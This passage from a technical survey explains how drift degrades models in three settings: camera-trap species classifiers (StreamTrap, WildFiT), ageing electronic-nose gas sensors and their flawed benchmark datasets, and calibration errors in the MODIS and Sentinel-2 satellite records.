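Jeon and colleagues gave B eight columns and A eight rows. If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, LoRA trains 16,384 numbers, 1.6% of the 1,048,576 that ordinary fine-tuning can alter. This makes the network less able to memorise a handful of images or overwrite what it learned in pretraining.

Jeon and colleagues tested balanced softmax and LoRA separately and together on 20 cameras, using training images from all intervals. Plain fine-tuning scored 85.9%, balanced softmax alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the two together 90.3%. Correcting the bias towards common species did not help by itself, so this bias is not the whole explanation for the failure of plain fine-tuning. One possible reason the correction did not help is that a network free to change all its weights can fit its few images of rare species almost perfectly. The loss is then near zero with or without the species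 counts, so the correction has little effect. LoRA makes such a close fit harder.

When trained on past data, the recipe did worse than the zero-shot model at five of the 20 cameras, by between 1.0 and 6.7 points, although Jeon and colleagues write that it consistently beats that model. The average gain across all 20 cameras was 6.4 points. The eight cameras with the lowest zero-shot accuracy (about 70% or less) gained 16 points on average, while the other 12 showed no gain on average.

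### Measuring the change in species

To describe how quickly the mix of species changes at a camera, Jeon and colleagues defined the Temporal Class Distribution Shift:

TCDS = 1/(n − 1) · Σ_j Σ_c |p_j(c) − p_{j+1}(c)|

where n is the number of intervals, p_j(c) is the share of species c among the images in interval j, and j runs from 1 to n − 1. Suppose a camera records 80% zebra and 20% wildebeest in one month, and 30% zebra and 70% wildebeest in the next. The shift is |0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7| = 1.0. The minimum is 0, for an unchanged mix, and the maximum is 2, when no species appears in both intervals. Two cameras that the paper shows as contrasting examples have values of 0.77 and 0.12.

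TCDS ignores backgrounds. If a fire burns off the grass but the same animals keep coming in the same proportions, TCDS is zero, even though every picture looks different. It also compares only neighbouring intervals, so it can miss a slow change. If the zebra share falls by five points a month for a year, from 80% to 20%, each step contributes 0.1 and TCDS is 0.1, although the direct difference between the first and last months is 1.2. TCDS can also be high for a camera whose mix of animals alternates between two states, even if nothing new ever appears.

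### How much of the loss comes from drift?

The reference model in the table above helps to separate drift from the general difficulty of camera-trap images. It trains on images from every interval and is tested on other images from those same intervals, so it does not have to generalise from past to future. Yet when Jeon and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to train such a model at every camera, it did worse than zero-shot BioCLIP 2 at 214 of the 546 cameras. Drift between past and future cannot explain those failures. Scarce and unbalanced images are the more likely cause, since the recipe reduced the number of failures from 214 to 72.

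Jeon and colleagues examined the worst of the remaining cases. At 16 cameras the reference model lost by five to ten points, and they found that this was mainly because of blurred, noisy or badly exposed pictures. At six it lost by more than ten points, which they attribute to an uneven split between training and test images. The split keeps each burst together, so most of the training images might come from the daytime and most of the test images from the night.

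On the 20 selected cameras, the recipe scored 8.2 points lower when trained only on past data than when trained on data from all intervals. Jeon and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to drift, but it probably overstates the effect of drift, because the model trained on all intervals also had more images to learn from. After the first interval, the model trained only on past data had seen about a month of images.

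The reference model also did badly on rare animals. When Jeon and colleagues added the previously excluded rare species to the test at ten cameras, it scored 66.8%, compared with 73.1% for the zero-shot model and 73.4% for the model trained on past intervals. They suspect that it had adapted too closely to the common species. This is a serious drawback for conservation, since rare animals are often the reason for putting up the camera.

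In another test, Jeon and colleagues stopped updating the model partway through the record at eight cameras that had run for more than a year. Without any updates, accuracy on later intervals was 76.2%. It was 73.1% when updates stopped after the first quarter of the intervals, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three quarters, compared with 84.9% when updates continued throughout. In a record just over a year long, the first quarter covers about one season, and a model trained on one season did worse than one with no local training. The figures are not strictly comparable, because fewer intervals remain after a later stopping point. They still fit a suggestion in *Continually Adapt or Not (CAN)?* that a camera may need updates less often over time.

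### Deciding when to update

At the end of each interval, an ecologist has to choose between labelling the new pictures to update the model and keeping the model as it is. Labelling costs money, and the updated model may be worse than the old one. The better choice depends on the next interval's pictures, which the camera has not taken yet.

Jeon and colleagues tested two ways to decide, without labels, whether to update the model. The first updated the model when its average confidence on the new pictures fell below a threshold. The second compared image features, the lists of numbers that a network computes from a picture, and updated the model when the features of the new pictures were too far from those of the known species. Updating was better in half of the test cases, which came from 80 cameras.

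Both methods chose correctly only 47–48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Balanced accuracy was 75.9% using confidence and 76.4% using image features, compared with 77.4% for random choices and about 77.5% for always updating. Perfect decisions would have given 87.8%, an advantage over the simple methods that Jeon and colleagues put at 11.34%.

The failure is understandable because both methods measure how unusual this month's pictures are, while the value of an update depends on next month's animals and on whether the new pictures include enough of the right species to learn from. A month of unfamiliar snow scenes may be useless for training if only one species appears in them.

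Updating the model when the old one was better reduced average accuracy from 86.2% to 65.3%. Keeping the old model when an update would have helped gave 64.6% instead of 89.6%. These gaps are probably somewhat inflated, because Jeon and colleagues sorted the cases by the same test scores they then averaged, so random errors in the scores widen the gaps. They also chose to include equal numbers of both kinds of case, so the split does not show how often an update improves accuracy in practice.

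### Corrections chosen in hindsight

Three further techniques adjust a model after fine-tuning. Logit calibration adds a constant γ to the scores of species that were absent or scarce in the training data, to offset the way training pushed them down. Weight interpolation mixes the pretrained weights θ with the fine-tuned weights θ′:

θ(α) = αθ + (1 − α)θ′

Setting α = 0 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 1 gives the original BioCLIP 2, and values in between retain some of each. The third technique returns to an older model. If drift recurs, a model from last spring may suit this spring better than last month's model.

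On 50 cameras, models trained on past data with the recipe scored 79.8%. Calibration raised this to 83.7%, weight interpolation to 83.2%, and choosing between the current and older models to 86.1%. Using the best technique for each camera gave 86.7%, close to the reference model's 87.0%.

Ecologists could not have obtained these gains in the field, because Jeon and colleagues used the test results to choose their settings and models. They picked the values of γ and α that gave the best results, and for each interval they picked the model that scored highest on that interval's test images. They state that the results are upper bounds. Choosing the highest score also favours models that did well by luck. Suppose a camera has ten models that are all truly 80% accurate, and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of three points. The highest of the ten scores will average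 about 84.6%. The large gain from older models is consistent with seasonal conditions returning, but some of it may be due to luck.

### Pasting stored animals onto new backgrounds

StreamTrap's updates need people to label new pictures of animals. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models* (Rastikerdar et al., 2024) describes WildFiT, a system that needs no such labelling and runs on a small computer attached to the camera. The researchers first measured how much accuracy a small network lost at three Serengeti sites. The network had trained on pictures from 154 other locations and from the beginning of each site's record. Between the first third of the record and the last, its accuracy fell from 80.6% to 52.1% at one site, from 67.9% to 59.2% at another and from 87.9% to 63.8% at the third.

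WildFiT makes new training pictures using the background at the camera's site, which the camera can photograph at any time, even when no animals come. The computer stores cut-out pictures of animals from the original training data and pastes them onto recent backgrounds. Each animal goes roughly where it stood in its original picture, herd animals appear in groups, and nocturnal animals appear at night. These rules raised accuracy by 4.0 points over random placement. The new pictures need no human labels because the pasted animals are already identified.

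WildFiT uses two drift detectors. One compares the pixels of a new background with those of a recent background from about the same time of day. The other compares the mix of species in the latest predictions, at least 100 of them, with the mix at the last update. When either detects a change, WildFiT estimates the current network's accuracy from pasted pictures that match the new conditions, and retrains only if the accuracy has dropped. The harbour alarm had no such check on whether the detectors had become less accurate, and Jeon and colleagues did not include one among the methods they compared.

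Rastikerdar and colleagues tested the system on three collections, two from the Serengeti and one from Enonkishu in Kenya. Average accuracy at the test sites was:

| Method | Serengeti S1 | Serengeti S4 | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real, correctly labelled animals from the site | 66.0% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
| One update with pasted animals | 79.8% | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Repeated updates after background changes | 91.1% | 87.1% | 75.8% |
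| Repeated updates after background or species changes | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

The pasted animals worked better than the real ones because a site yields few pictures of most species, while the stored cut-outs cover every species in the test. Responding to new backgrounds added 9.8 to 12.4 points. Also responding to changes in the species mix added at most another 1.8. This suggests that TCDS, which focuses on species, can miss the more damaging changes, those in the background.

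That comparison may not generalise, for two reasons. The single update used 80 backgrounds, while the later versions could accumulate up to 400, so some of the gain may come from more backgrounds rather than newer ones. WildFiT's network also takes the whole picture as input, whereas StreamTrap crops each image to the animal and a margin around it, which leaves less background that could cause errors.

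With a check before each update, WildFiT needed up to 50% fewer updates than on a fixed schedule and was up to 1.5% more accurate. Rastikerdar and colleagues also replayed 37 days of recorded pictures from one Serengeti site on the small computer. It ran the check nearly 1,000 times and retrained the network seven times, which took about three minutes each time on average. The whole run used 11.2 watt-hours, roughly the energy in three AA batteries, about half of it for the seven updates. The system can adapt to new surroundings and new proportions of known animals, but it cannot learn a species that is missing from its stored cut-outs.

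## Electronic noses with ageing gas sensors

An electronic nose is an array of gas sensors with a program that identifies a gas or a smell from their combined readings. Its uses include food inspection, pollution monitoring and the detection of dangerous gases. Its sensors change over time, so the same gas can produce different readings a year later, whereas at the Danish harbour and the camera-trap sites most of the change was in the scenes the cameras recorded.

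### How the sensors identify a gas

Most research on this problem concerns metal-oxide sensors, and *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* (2026) explains how they work. A heater keeps a thin film, usually of tin dioxide, at 200 to 500 °C. Oxygen from the air sticks to the hot surface and traps electrons, which raises the film's electrical resistance. Gases such as ethanol, acetone and carbon monoxide react with this oxygen and release the electrons, so the resistance falls. Ozone and nitrogen dioxide raise the resistance.

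A single sensor cannot identify a gas, because many gases lower its resistance. An electronic nose therefore combines several sensors, typically 4 to 16, that use different oxides or operating temperatures. Each gas affects some sensors more than others, and a classifier learns the resulting patterns.

The heat that makes the film reactive also makes its grains grow, which reduces the surface available to the gas. Sulphur compounds and silicone vapours can bind to the surface permanently. Water vapour competes with the gas for places on the surface, so the readings also vary with humidity, which changes by the hour and by the season. Large temperature changes also affect the readings, despite the heater. The effects of humidity can reverse with the weather, but grain growth is permanent. Sensors in the same array also age at different rates, which distorts the pattern that the classifier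 relies on.

### Baseline and sensitivity

The baseline is a sensor's resistance in clean air, and its sensitivity is how much that resistance changes when a given amount of gas arrives. Either can drift. Suppose that two new sensors, A and B, both read 50 kΩ in clean air. Ethanol lowers A by 20 kΩ and B by 10, and acetone lowers both by 10. Sensor B stays as it is, while A ages in one of two ways (all figures invented):

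| Condition of sensor A | A in clean air | A in ethanol | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50 kΩ | 30 kΩ | −20 kΩ | −10 kΩ |
| Baseline shifted by 10 kΩ | 60 kΩ | 40 kΩ | −20 kΩ | −10 kΩ |
| Half the sensitivity | 50 kΩ | 40 kΩ | −10 kΩ | −10 kΩ |

In both aged conditions, ethanol makes both sensors read 40 kΩ, the same readings acetone gave when the sensors were new. A classifier that uses the raw readings will therefore mistake ethanol for acetone. If A's baseline has shifted, subtracting the clean-air reading corrects the error, because the changes are again −20 and −10 kΩ. If A has lost half its sensitivity, the changes are −10 and −10 kΩ, and the classifier still reports acetone.

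As a gas sensor ages, readings that used to indicate acetone can come to indicate ethanol, which is concept drift in the narrow sense. A classifier trained on measurements from before the sensor aged can therefore learn the wrong answer. Operators can see a shifted baseline whenever clean air flows over the sensors, but they need a known gas to detect lost sensitivity, which is why instrument calibration uses one.

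### Three years of readings from sixteen sensors

The standard benchmark is a dataset that Vergara and colleagues published in 2012. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes how the laboratory in San Diego collected it. Sixteen commercial sensors, four each of four types, sat in a small sealed chamber. In each measurement, clean dry air flowed through the chamber for 50 seconds, then air with one of six gases for 100 seconds, then clean air for 200 seconds. The gases were ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene, at many concentrations. The researchers collected 13,910 measurements over 36 months and divided them into ten batches in chronological order.

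The published files contain eight numbers for each sensor's response, or 128 for the whole array. Two are the size of the change in resistance and a normalised version of it, and the other six describe how quickly the resistance rises and falls. A constant shift in the baseline cancels out of at least seven of the eight, because they depend only on changes in resistance. A shifted baseline is therefore unlikely to explain most of the accuracy that models lose on this benchmark.

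Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *TDACNN*, trained a neural network on the 445 measurements of batch 1 and tested it on all the later ones:

| Test batch | Months | Measurements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–4, 8–10 | 1,244 | 89.6% |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 83.8% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 75.6% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 74.4% |
| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 62.1% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 294 | 75.1% |
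| 9 | 24, 30 | 470 | 60.9% |
| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 50.9% |

This network, which was designed to resist drift, averaged 72.2% accuracy over the nine test batches. Simpler methods averaged less, with 66.5% for linear discriminant analysis (a classical statistical method), 63.6% for a support vector machine and 61.8% for LeNet, the best of the ordinary convolutional networks. VGG19, a much larger image network, scored 21.0%, barely better than guessing among six gases.

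In a later study, a small network trained and tested on measurements from the same batch averaged 97.9% accuracy over the ten batches, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With only ten values, no batch can have scored below about 87%, so batch 10 is not simply harder than the others.

Ageing may still not account for the whole decline. Batch 2 contains five measurements of toluene and batches 3 to 5 contain none, but toluene makes up a fifth of batch 6. If the network confuses toluene with another gas, its accuracy falls when toluene returns, even if the sensors have not aged in the meantime. The mix of concentrations also differs between batches.

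Zhang, Xiang and colleagues also trained a separate network on each batch and tested it on all later batches, which fills the upper part of a drift matrix. In these tests, the newest labelled data were not always the best to train on. The network trained on batch 1 scored 50.9% on batch 10. Training on batch 6 gave 59.8%, batch 7 gave 65.8% and batch 8 gave 72.2%, but batch 9, the most recent, gave only 47.6%. Batch 9 is larger than batch 8, so a shortage of data does not explain the drop.

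### Four classifiers and a vote

TDACNN, the network in the table, belongs to a family of methods called domain adaptation, which try to keep a model accurate when the data it receives differ from its training data. Most of them need measurements from the later period, usually without labels. TDACNN uses none in training. It works as follows:

1. Each sensor has its own branch of the network, which passes that sensor's eight numbers through three stages of convolution (small filters that combine neighbouring values).
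2. Four classifiers take their inputs from different depths of these branches. The idea is that drift may spoil some of the intermediate results and leave others usable.
3. Training on the labelled batch reduces the sum of the four classifiers' errors. The loss also contains a penalty that pulls measurements of the same gas together and pushes different gases apart, so that a reading can drift somewhat before it looks like another gas. The penalty shrinks as training proceeds.
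4. For a new measurement, each classifier picks a gas. If all four agree, that is the answer. If they disagree, the network calculates a score for each gas c that at least one of them picked:

score(c) = Σ p_n / s(d_n)

The sum runs over the classifiers that picked c. p_n is the probability that classifier n assigns to c, and d_n is the distance between the new measurement's features and those of the training measurements of c. The function s converts this distance into a number between 0 and 1. A classifier's answer therefore counts for more if the new measurement resembles the training examples of the gas it picked.

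Suppose two classifiers each pick acetone with a probability of 0.8 and a converted distance of 0.8, and two others each pick ethanol with a probability of 0.6 and a converted distance of 0.4. Acetone scores 0.8/0.8 + 0.8/0.8 = 2.0 and ethanol scores 0.6/0.4 + 0.6/0.4 = 3.0, so the network reports ethanol, although the classifiers that picked acetone were more confident.

The vote added little accuracy. With batch 1 as training data, the four classifiers averaged 68.3%, 69.7%, 72.3% and 71.9% on their own, and the vote scored 72.2%. The vote is useful because nobody has to know in advance which classifier will be most accurate. Even the weakest classifier beat linear discriminant analysis, so most of the improvement must come from the branches and the training.

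Newer labels helped more. When Zhang, Xiang and colleagues trained the network on the batch immediately before each test batch instead of always on batch 1, its average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 81.5%.

### Aligning old and new readings

Other methods also train on unlabelled measurements from the later period. *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a network that learns from labelled batches 1 and 2 and from the unlabelled readings of the batch to be identified. The network gives each new reading a provisional gas label, then adjusts its features until the readings for each gas are distributed as they were in the old batches.

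The two-sensor example shows when this can work. After sensor A has lost half its sensitivity, ethanol produces changes of −10 and −10, and acetone produces changes of −5 and −10. If the new batch contains both gases, its readings form two groups, and the network can match them to the two old groups. If it contains only ethanol, the readings are the same as the old readings for acetone, and no method can detect the error without a label or some other information. This could easily happen to an operator who meets one gas at a time.

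The method averaged 83.2% on batches 3 to 10, weighted by batch size, but reached only 66.8% on batch 10. The paper compares the 83.2% average with 64.6% for TDACNN. The TDACNN scores are identical to those in the table above, so they come from a network trained on batch 1 alone. The new method was trained on 1,689 labelled measurements, nearly four times as many as TDACNN.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used different settings for each test batch, including the number of layers and the learning rate, which ranged from 0.00075 to 0.009. Choosing such settings well normally takes labelled examples from the new batch, but the method is supposed to work without them.

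### Distillation with thirty repeated tests

Most studies of the benchmark report a single test run, but Lin and Zhan (2026) repeated theirs 30 times in *Sensor-Drift Compensation in Electronic-Nose-Based Gas Recognition Using Knowledge Distillation*. In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Lin and Zhan first trained a teacher on labelled measurements from earlier batches and used it to estimate the probability of each gas for every old measurement and for unlabelled measurements from the new batch. They then trained a student to match these probabilities, using roughly equal numbers of old and new measurements at each training step.

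A setting called the temperature, T, controls how definite the teacher's probabilities are. The teacher divides its scores by T before applying the softmax function. If the scores for three gases are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, and 47%, 32% and 21% at T = 5. The softer probabilities retain more information about which gases resemble each other, and Lin and Zhan argue that they also keep the student from fitting the old batches too closely. The student never receives a correct label for the new batch, so it can still learn the teacher's mistakes.

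They trained either on batch 1 alone or on all the batches before the one to be identified. They randomly split each new batch in half, using one half to choose the settings and the other for testing. They compared distillation with the same network without compensation, and with an established method that projects old and new readings onto directions in which they differ little. Distillation gave the most improvements and the fewest significant losses. Combining the two methods was no better than distillation alone.

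The largest relative improvement for any batch was 18%, which would, for example, raise accuracy from 50% to 59%. That is far below the 97.9% that the same type of network reached within a single batch.

The 30 repeated tests show that the results do not depend on one lucky split, but the tests are not independent because every split divides the same measurements from the same sensors. The significance tests therefore cannot show whether distillation would help another array that aged differently.

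The choice of T also relied on labels from the new batch. Lin and Zhan tried nine values and kept the one with the best average accuracy on the validation halves of all 30 splits. Almost every measurement was in the validation half of some split, so the test data also influenced the choice. For batch 10, each validation half contains 1,800 labelled measurements, four times as many as all of batch 1. An operator with that many could train a new network on them and would probably get much higher accuracy.

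### A gas identified before its release

Another dataset, published by Vergara and colleagues in 2013, had a flaw that inflated results for years before anyone noticed. They made the recordings over 16 months in a wind tunnel, using 72 metal-oxide sensors on nine boards. They tested each combination of ten gases, six distances from the source, three wind speeds and five sensor voltages 20 times, for a total of 18,000 recordings. Each recording lasted 260 seconds, with the gas released 20 seconds in.

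Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, read the time of each recording from its file name. The laboratory had recorded the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart, and never alternated gases from one recording to the next, although the original description could give the impression that the order was random. The sensors' baselines drifted over the same months, so each gas had its own typical baseline.

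To find out how much this mattered, Dennler and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on the readings from a single tenth of a second. They used one board, one wind speed and one voltage, with about 20 recordings of each gas, and randomly assigned 80% of the recordings to training and 20% to testing. With readings from the first tenth of a second, almost 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel, the classifier identified the gas correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It had learned to recognise when a recording was made, which was enough to identify the gas because each gas was recorded in a different period.

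Subtracting the baseline did not remove the problem. Dennler and colleagues subtracted each sensor's average over the first tenth of a second, which reduced accuracy at that moment to chance. By the fifth second, still 15 seconds before the gas was released, accuracy was clearly above chance again. The sensors also drift slightly during a recording, and this drift differed from block to block.

To minimise drift, Dennler and colleagues then chose three gases recorded close together in time (methanol, ethylene and butanol), left out the sensor type that drifted most, and used a board with a steadier baseline. On the raw readings, accuracy was about 75% before the release and hardly rose afterwards, so the gas itself made almost no difference. After baseline correction, the results followed the pattern expected from a sound experiment, with accuracy only slightly above the chance level of 33.3%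 until the release and then climbing slowly to slightly above 60%.

The 60% is a poor estimate of what such sensors can do. The steadier board stood to one side of the gas plume and probably received less gas. There were also only about 60 recordings for three gases at one wind speed and one voltage, so the figure could easily be several points too high or too low. Still, the full dataset gave 100% with ten gases, which should have been harder to tell apart than three.

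### What the flaw means for published results

Dennler and colleagues identified at least 17 publications that tested gas classification on the wind-tunnel data and probably reported inflated results. The near-perfect scores also set a false standard. Researchers may have abandoned sound methods because these scored lower on other data than rival methods did on the wind-tunnel data. Studies that used the recordings to estimate the distance to a gas source are not affected, since they rely on turbulence and do not try to identify the gas.

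A chronological split would normally expose this kind of error, but it is largely impractical here because the gases were measured in blocks, so some would appear only in the training set and others only in the test set. Dennler and colleagues recommend that future datasets measure gases in random order or, if that isn't possible, in several blocks per gas, so that training and test data can come from different blocks. They also recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals.

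One of the 17 publications was a 2020 paper by Imam and Cleland on a network modelled on the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells. It ran on Loihi, an experimental Intel chip whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses. In *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2023) repeated part of the work and found that the network recognised toluene just as well from readings taken five seconds before the gas was released.

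Dennler and colleagues found a second problem, unrelated to drift. Most of the original tests used the training recordings, with 60% of the values replaced by noise. When the team tested the network on separate recordings of the same gases, it failed to identify the gases. A simple lookup table, written in eight lines of code, matched or beat the network on the original task. The first analysis, published two years earlier, had included a call for researchers to re-examine their results. Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) replied to the criticism of their results.

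The 36-month dataset does not have the same weakness when models are trained on early batches and tested on later ones, because a baseline typical of month 1 does not help a model in month 36. According to the dataset's description, the gases came in random order. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the public files contain processed features, not the original recordings. The flaw in the wind-tunnel dataset could be found because the team had shared its raw data and recording times.

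Both datasets remain influential. The 2026 review calls the wind-tunnel data an "ideal testbed" for methods that must handle ageing sensors and a changing environment. It also warns that researchers rely so heavily on the 36-month benchmark that they may be fitting their methods to its peculiarities. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, 2026) tested a network derived from Imam and Cleland's on the 36-month benchmark but reported, for each method, only the gas with the best result, so it doesn't show how well the network handles the other five gases.

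### A newer dataset with a fixed daily order

*Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch, 2025) presents 700 recordings made over 12 months with a commercial electronic nose that has 62 sensors. The five kinds of sample were a weak ethanol solution and two concentrations each of the aroma compounds diacetyl and 2-phenylethanol. The dataset includes the raw readings, with times, temperatures and humidity. Each sensor's baseline varied by 26% to 41% (the standard deviation divided by the mean) between the cleanest readings of different days, but by only about 1% within a single day.

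Wörner and colleagues measured every kind of sample on each of the 39 days in the dataset. The kind of sample therefore can't be inferred from the date, which avoids the main flaw of the wind-tunnel data. Each kind also appears throughout the year, so the data can be split chronologically.

However, the measurements followed the same order every day: three of ethanol, then three each of weak diacetyl, strong diacetyl, ethanol again, weak 2-phenylethanol and strong 2-phenylethanol. Each measurement took 20 minutes, so a recording that began between two and three hours into the sequence was always of strong diacetyl. If the sensors warm up or become contaminated in a similar way every day, a classifier could learn the time of day instead of the smell. Testing on later days would not reveal this, because they follow the same order.

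The small variation within a day suggests that the effect is weaker than in the wind tunnel, but the wind-tunnel recordings also contained enough short-term drift to identify the gas. Anyone can run the same test on the new data by trying to identify each sample from the clean-air readings before it. Randomizing the order of the samples each day would have removed this uncertainty.

### Ordinary air and regular retraining

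These three datasets come from laboratories. Kiselev, Sysoev and colleagues (2018), in *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose*, tested electronic noses in ordinary room air and found that readings could change much faster. In one experiment, they trained a device on two kinds of apple and a honey within 15 minutes. Readings taken immediately afterwards matched the training data well, but after a 40-minute pause, readings for the same foods were far from the training data. Sensors do not age noticeably in 40 minutes, and the researchers conclude that accidental changes in the surrounding air, including its humidity, cause most of the instability in practice.

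They doubt that any processing of the readings can solve this, because a new component in the air adds information that was absent from the training data. They instead expose the device to known samples at regular intervals, add the readings to the training set and discard outdated ones. They found that this worked for both changes in the air and long-term ageing. It also supplies the labels that compensation methods are designed to do without, but users must keep samples of every target smell at hand. A replacement array needs its own training, since no two arrays respond in quite the same way.

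## Satellite instruments and cameras that age

Users of an electronic nose can expose it to a known gas to find out how it has changed. Nobody can do that for an instrument in orbit, so its operators need reference targets that it can observe from there. For about a decade, those targets proved insufficient for MODIS, one of NASA's best-known instruments, which measures reflected sunlight in separate bands such as blue, red and near-infrared. NASA flies one MODIS on the Terra satellite, with data since 2000, and another on Aqua, with data since 2002. In each, a rotating two-sided mirror scans the ground and directs the light to detectors.

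### How Terra's instrument lost sensitivity

NASA found that in Terra's first year the mirror and the optics behind it lost 7–8% of their response to violet light and about 4% of their response to blue, but little at longer wavelengths. This probably happened because thin films settled on the optics and ultraviolet light then altered them chemically. *Scientific impact of MODIS C5 calibration degradation and C6+ improvements* (Lyapustin, Wang and colleagues, 2014) also describes an accident that affected Terra's instrument before launch. During a test, part of a door overheated, and its paint evaporated and coated some of the optics. Technicians cleaned off what they could see, but the two sides of the mirror behaved differently from then on.

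Instrument calibration is simple in principle. If a target should read 0.50 and the instrument reads 0.48, operators multiply its readings by 0.50/0.48. The main target on MODIS is a white plate, the solar diffuser, which reflects sunlight into the instrument. The plate darkens too, so a separate monitor tracks its condition. Suppose the reading from the plate has fallen by 10%, and the operators believe that the plate has darkened by 7%. They attribute the remaining 3% to the instrument. If the plate has really darkened by only 3%, the instrument has lost about 7%, and its corrected readings are still 4% too low. (These figures are invented.)

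In May 2003 the door that shields Terra's plate from the Sun malfunctioned. The operators left it open permanently, and the plate then degraded faster. They could also observe the Moon about nine times a year, but the plate and the Moon each test the mirror at only one angle. The operators wrongly assumed that the change at all other angles followed a straight line between those two.

### Forests that seemed to turn brown

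Ecologists use MODIS to follow vegetation through the normalised difference vegetation index:

NDVI = (N − R) / (N + R)

where N is the reflectance in the near-infrared, meaning the share of the incoming light that the surface reflects, and R is the reflectance in red. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, so a forest with N = 0.40 and R = 0.04 has an NDVI of 0.82. If both bands lose the same fraction of their sensitivity, the fraction cancels out and the index stays the same.

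Wang, Morton and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of sensor degradation on the MODIS NDVI time series*, used desert sites with stable surfaces to check the data that NASA had already calibrated. Over about ten years, Terra's blue readings had fallen by nearly 7%, while Aqua's first three bands had changed by less than 2%. The formula for NDVI does not contain the blue band, but the correction for haze depends on it:

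1. Haze scatters sunlight back towards the satellite. Vegetation is dark in blue light, so the software attributes extra blue light above a forest to haze.
2. As the blue readings fall, the software estimates less haze than there is.
3. It then subtracts too little haze from the red band, so the leaves appear to reflect more red light, and NDVI falls.

Suppose haze over the example forest adds 0.020 to the red reading, R, and the software removes only 0.013. R is then 0.047 instead of 0.040, and NDVI falls from 0.82 to 0.79.

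In simulations of northern forest and tundra, Wang and colleagues found a false decline of 0.001 to 0.004 a year for near-vertical views. Holding the red and near-infrared bands constant hardly changed the result there, which confirms that the blue band was responsible. The upper figure is probably too high, because the simulation estimated haze from the blue band alone, while NASA's software also uses other bands. When Wang and colleagues instead used the decline in haze found in Terra's own data, the false trend was about 0.001 a year.

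In the real data, 17.4% of the NDVI trends from Terra over northern North America between 2002 and 2010 were significant declines, compared with 6.7% from Aqua. The two satellites observed the same forests, so changes in vegetation cannot explain most of this difference. A false decline can also hide real growth. In the simulations with a false decline of 0.003 a year, almost half of the real NDVI increases of 0.006 a year went undetected or appeared as declines.

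An alarm that compared new Terra images with old ones could not have distinguished an ageing instrument from a browning forest. Scientists recognised the problem from other measurements. Terra's record showed haze over land decreasing by about 27% per decade, but Aqua's showed no change, and ground measurements were consistent with Aqua's. Even so, Lyapustin and colleagues write that the trend was not obvious in the land and atmosphere data until about 2009 or 2010.

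Neither paper tested a neural network. Wang and colleagues expect little effect on studies of large, lasting changes in land cover. A network that estimates slight year-to-year changes in vegetation would be more at risk, because the false trend is about as large as the real ones.

### Recalibration and its own errors

NASA reprocessed the whole archive under a new calibration, Collection 6, which uses the desert sites to check the mirror at many angles. This removed most of the false trend but left a smaller error that returned every year, like recurring drift. Since about 2007, Terra's ageing instrument had become increasingly sensitive to polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. Air scatters polarised light towards the satellite, and the effect is strongest in winter, when the Sun is low.

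Lyapustin and colleagues corrected for polarisation, removed the remaining trends at four desert sites and matched Terra to Aqua. In a 500-kilometre square in the state of Georgia, the old Terra data had shown NDVI falling by 0.021 per decade. After the corrections, the decline was 0.011 for Terra and 0.008 for Aqua. Some of the remaining decline may be real, because the square includes the growing city of Atlanta.

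Researchers found that Collection 6 had overcorrected the blue and violet bands. In the violet band, the seasonal swings grew from year to year until the polarisation correction cancelled them.

### An offset of 1,000

A correction can also change a network's inputs overnight. The European Space Agency (ESA) stores images from its Sentinel-2 satellites as whole numbers. Until January 2022 the stored value was the reflectance multiplied by 10,000, so a reflectance of 0.05 became 500. ESA's *Level 2A Algorithms and Products* documents the change that came with processing version 04.00 on 25 January 2022. Users now have to calculate

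reflectance = (stored value + offset) / 10,000

where the offset is initially −1,000 for all bands. The same reflectance of 0.05 is therefore stored as 1,500.

ESA shifted the scale so that it can store slightly negative reflectance measurements, which noise can produce over very dark surfaces. The forum notice *Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products* explains that ESA's software used to replace these values with the lowest permitted number, which lost information.

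Most networks first normalise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. With a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the old value of 500 becomes (500 − 1,000)/500 = −1, and the new value of 1,500 becomes (1,500 − 1,000)/500 = +1. The same surface now appears brighter than average instead of darker, although nothing on the ground has changed. For a single pixel this is concept drift in the narrow sense, because a stored value of 1,500 used to represent a reflectance of 0.15 and now represents 0.05.

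Ignoring the offset also changes NDVI. A field with a reflectance of 0.05 in red and 0.40 in near-infrared has an NDVI of 0.78. If the calculation uses the new stored values without correcting for the offset, the result is (5,000 − 1,500)/(5,000 + 1,500), or 0.54. That error is many times larger than the one Terra's instrument accumulated in a decade. In the forum thread *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and harmonizeValues*, a user reported that NDVI was much lower in images from 25 January onwards, then realised that the calculation had left out the offset. Copernicus Australasia's *Sentinel-2 product upgrade*, a notice from a regional data hub, had warned of a high risk to users' processing systems.

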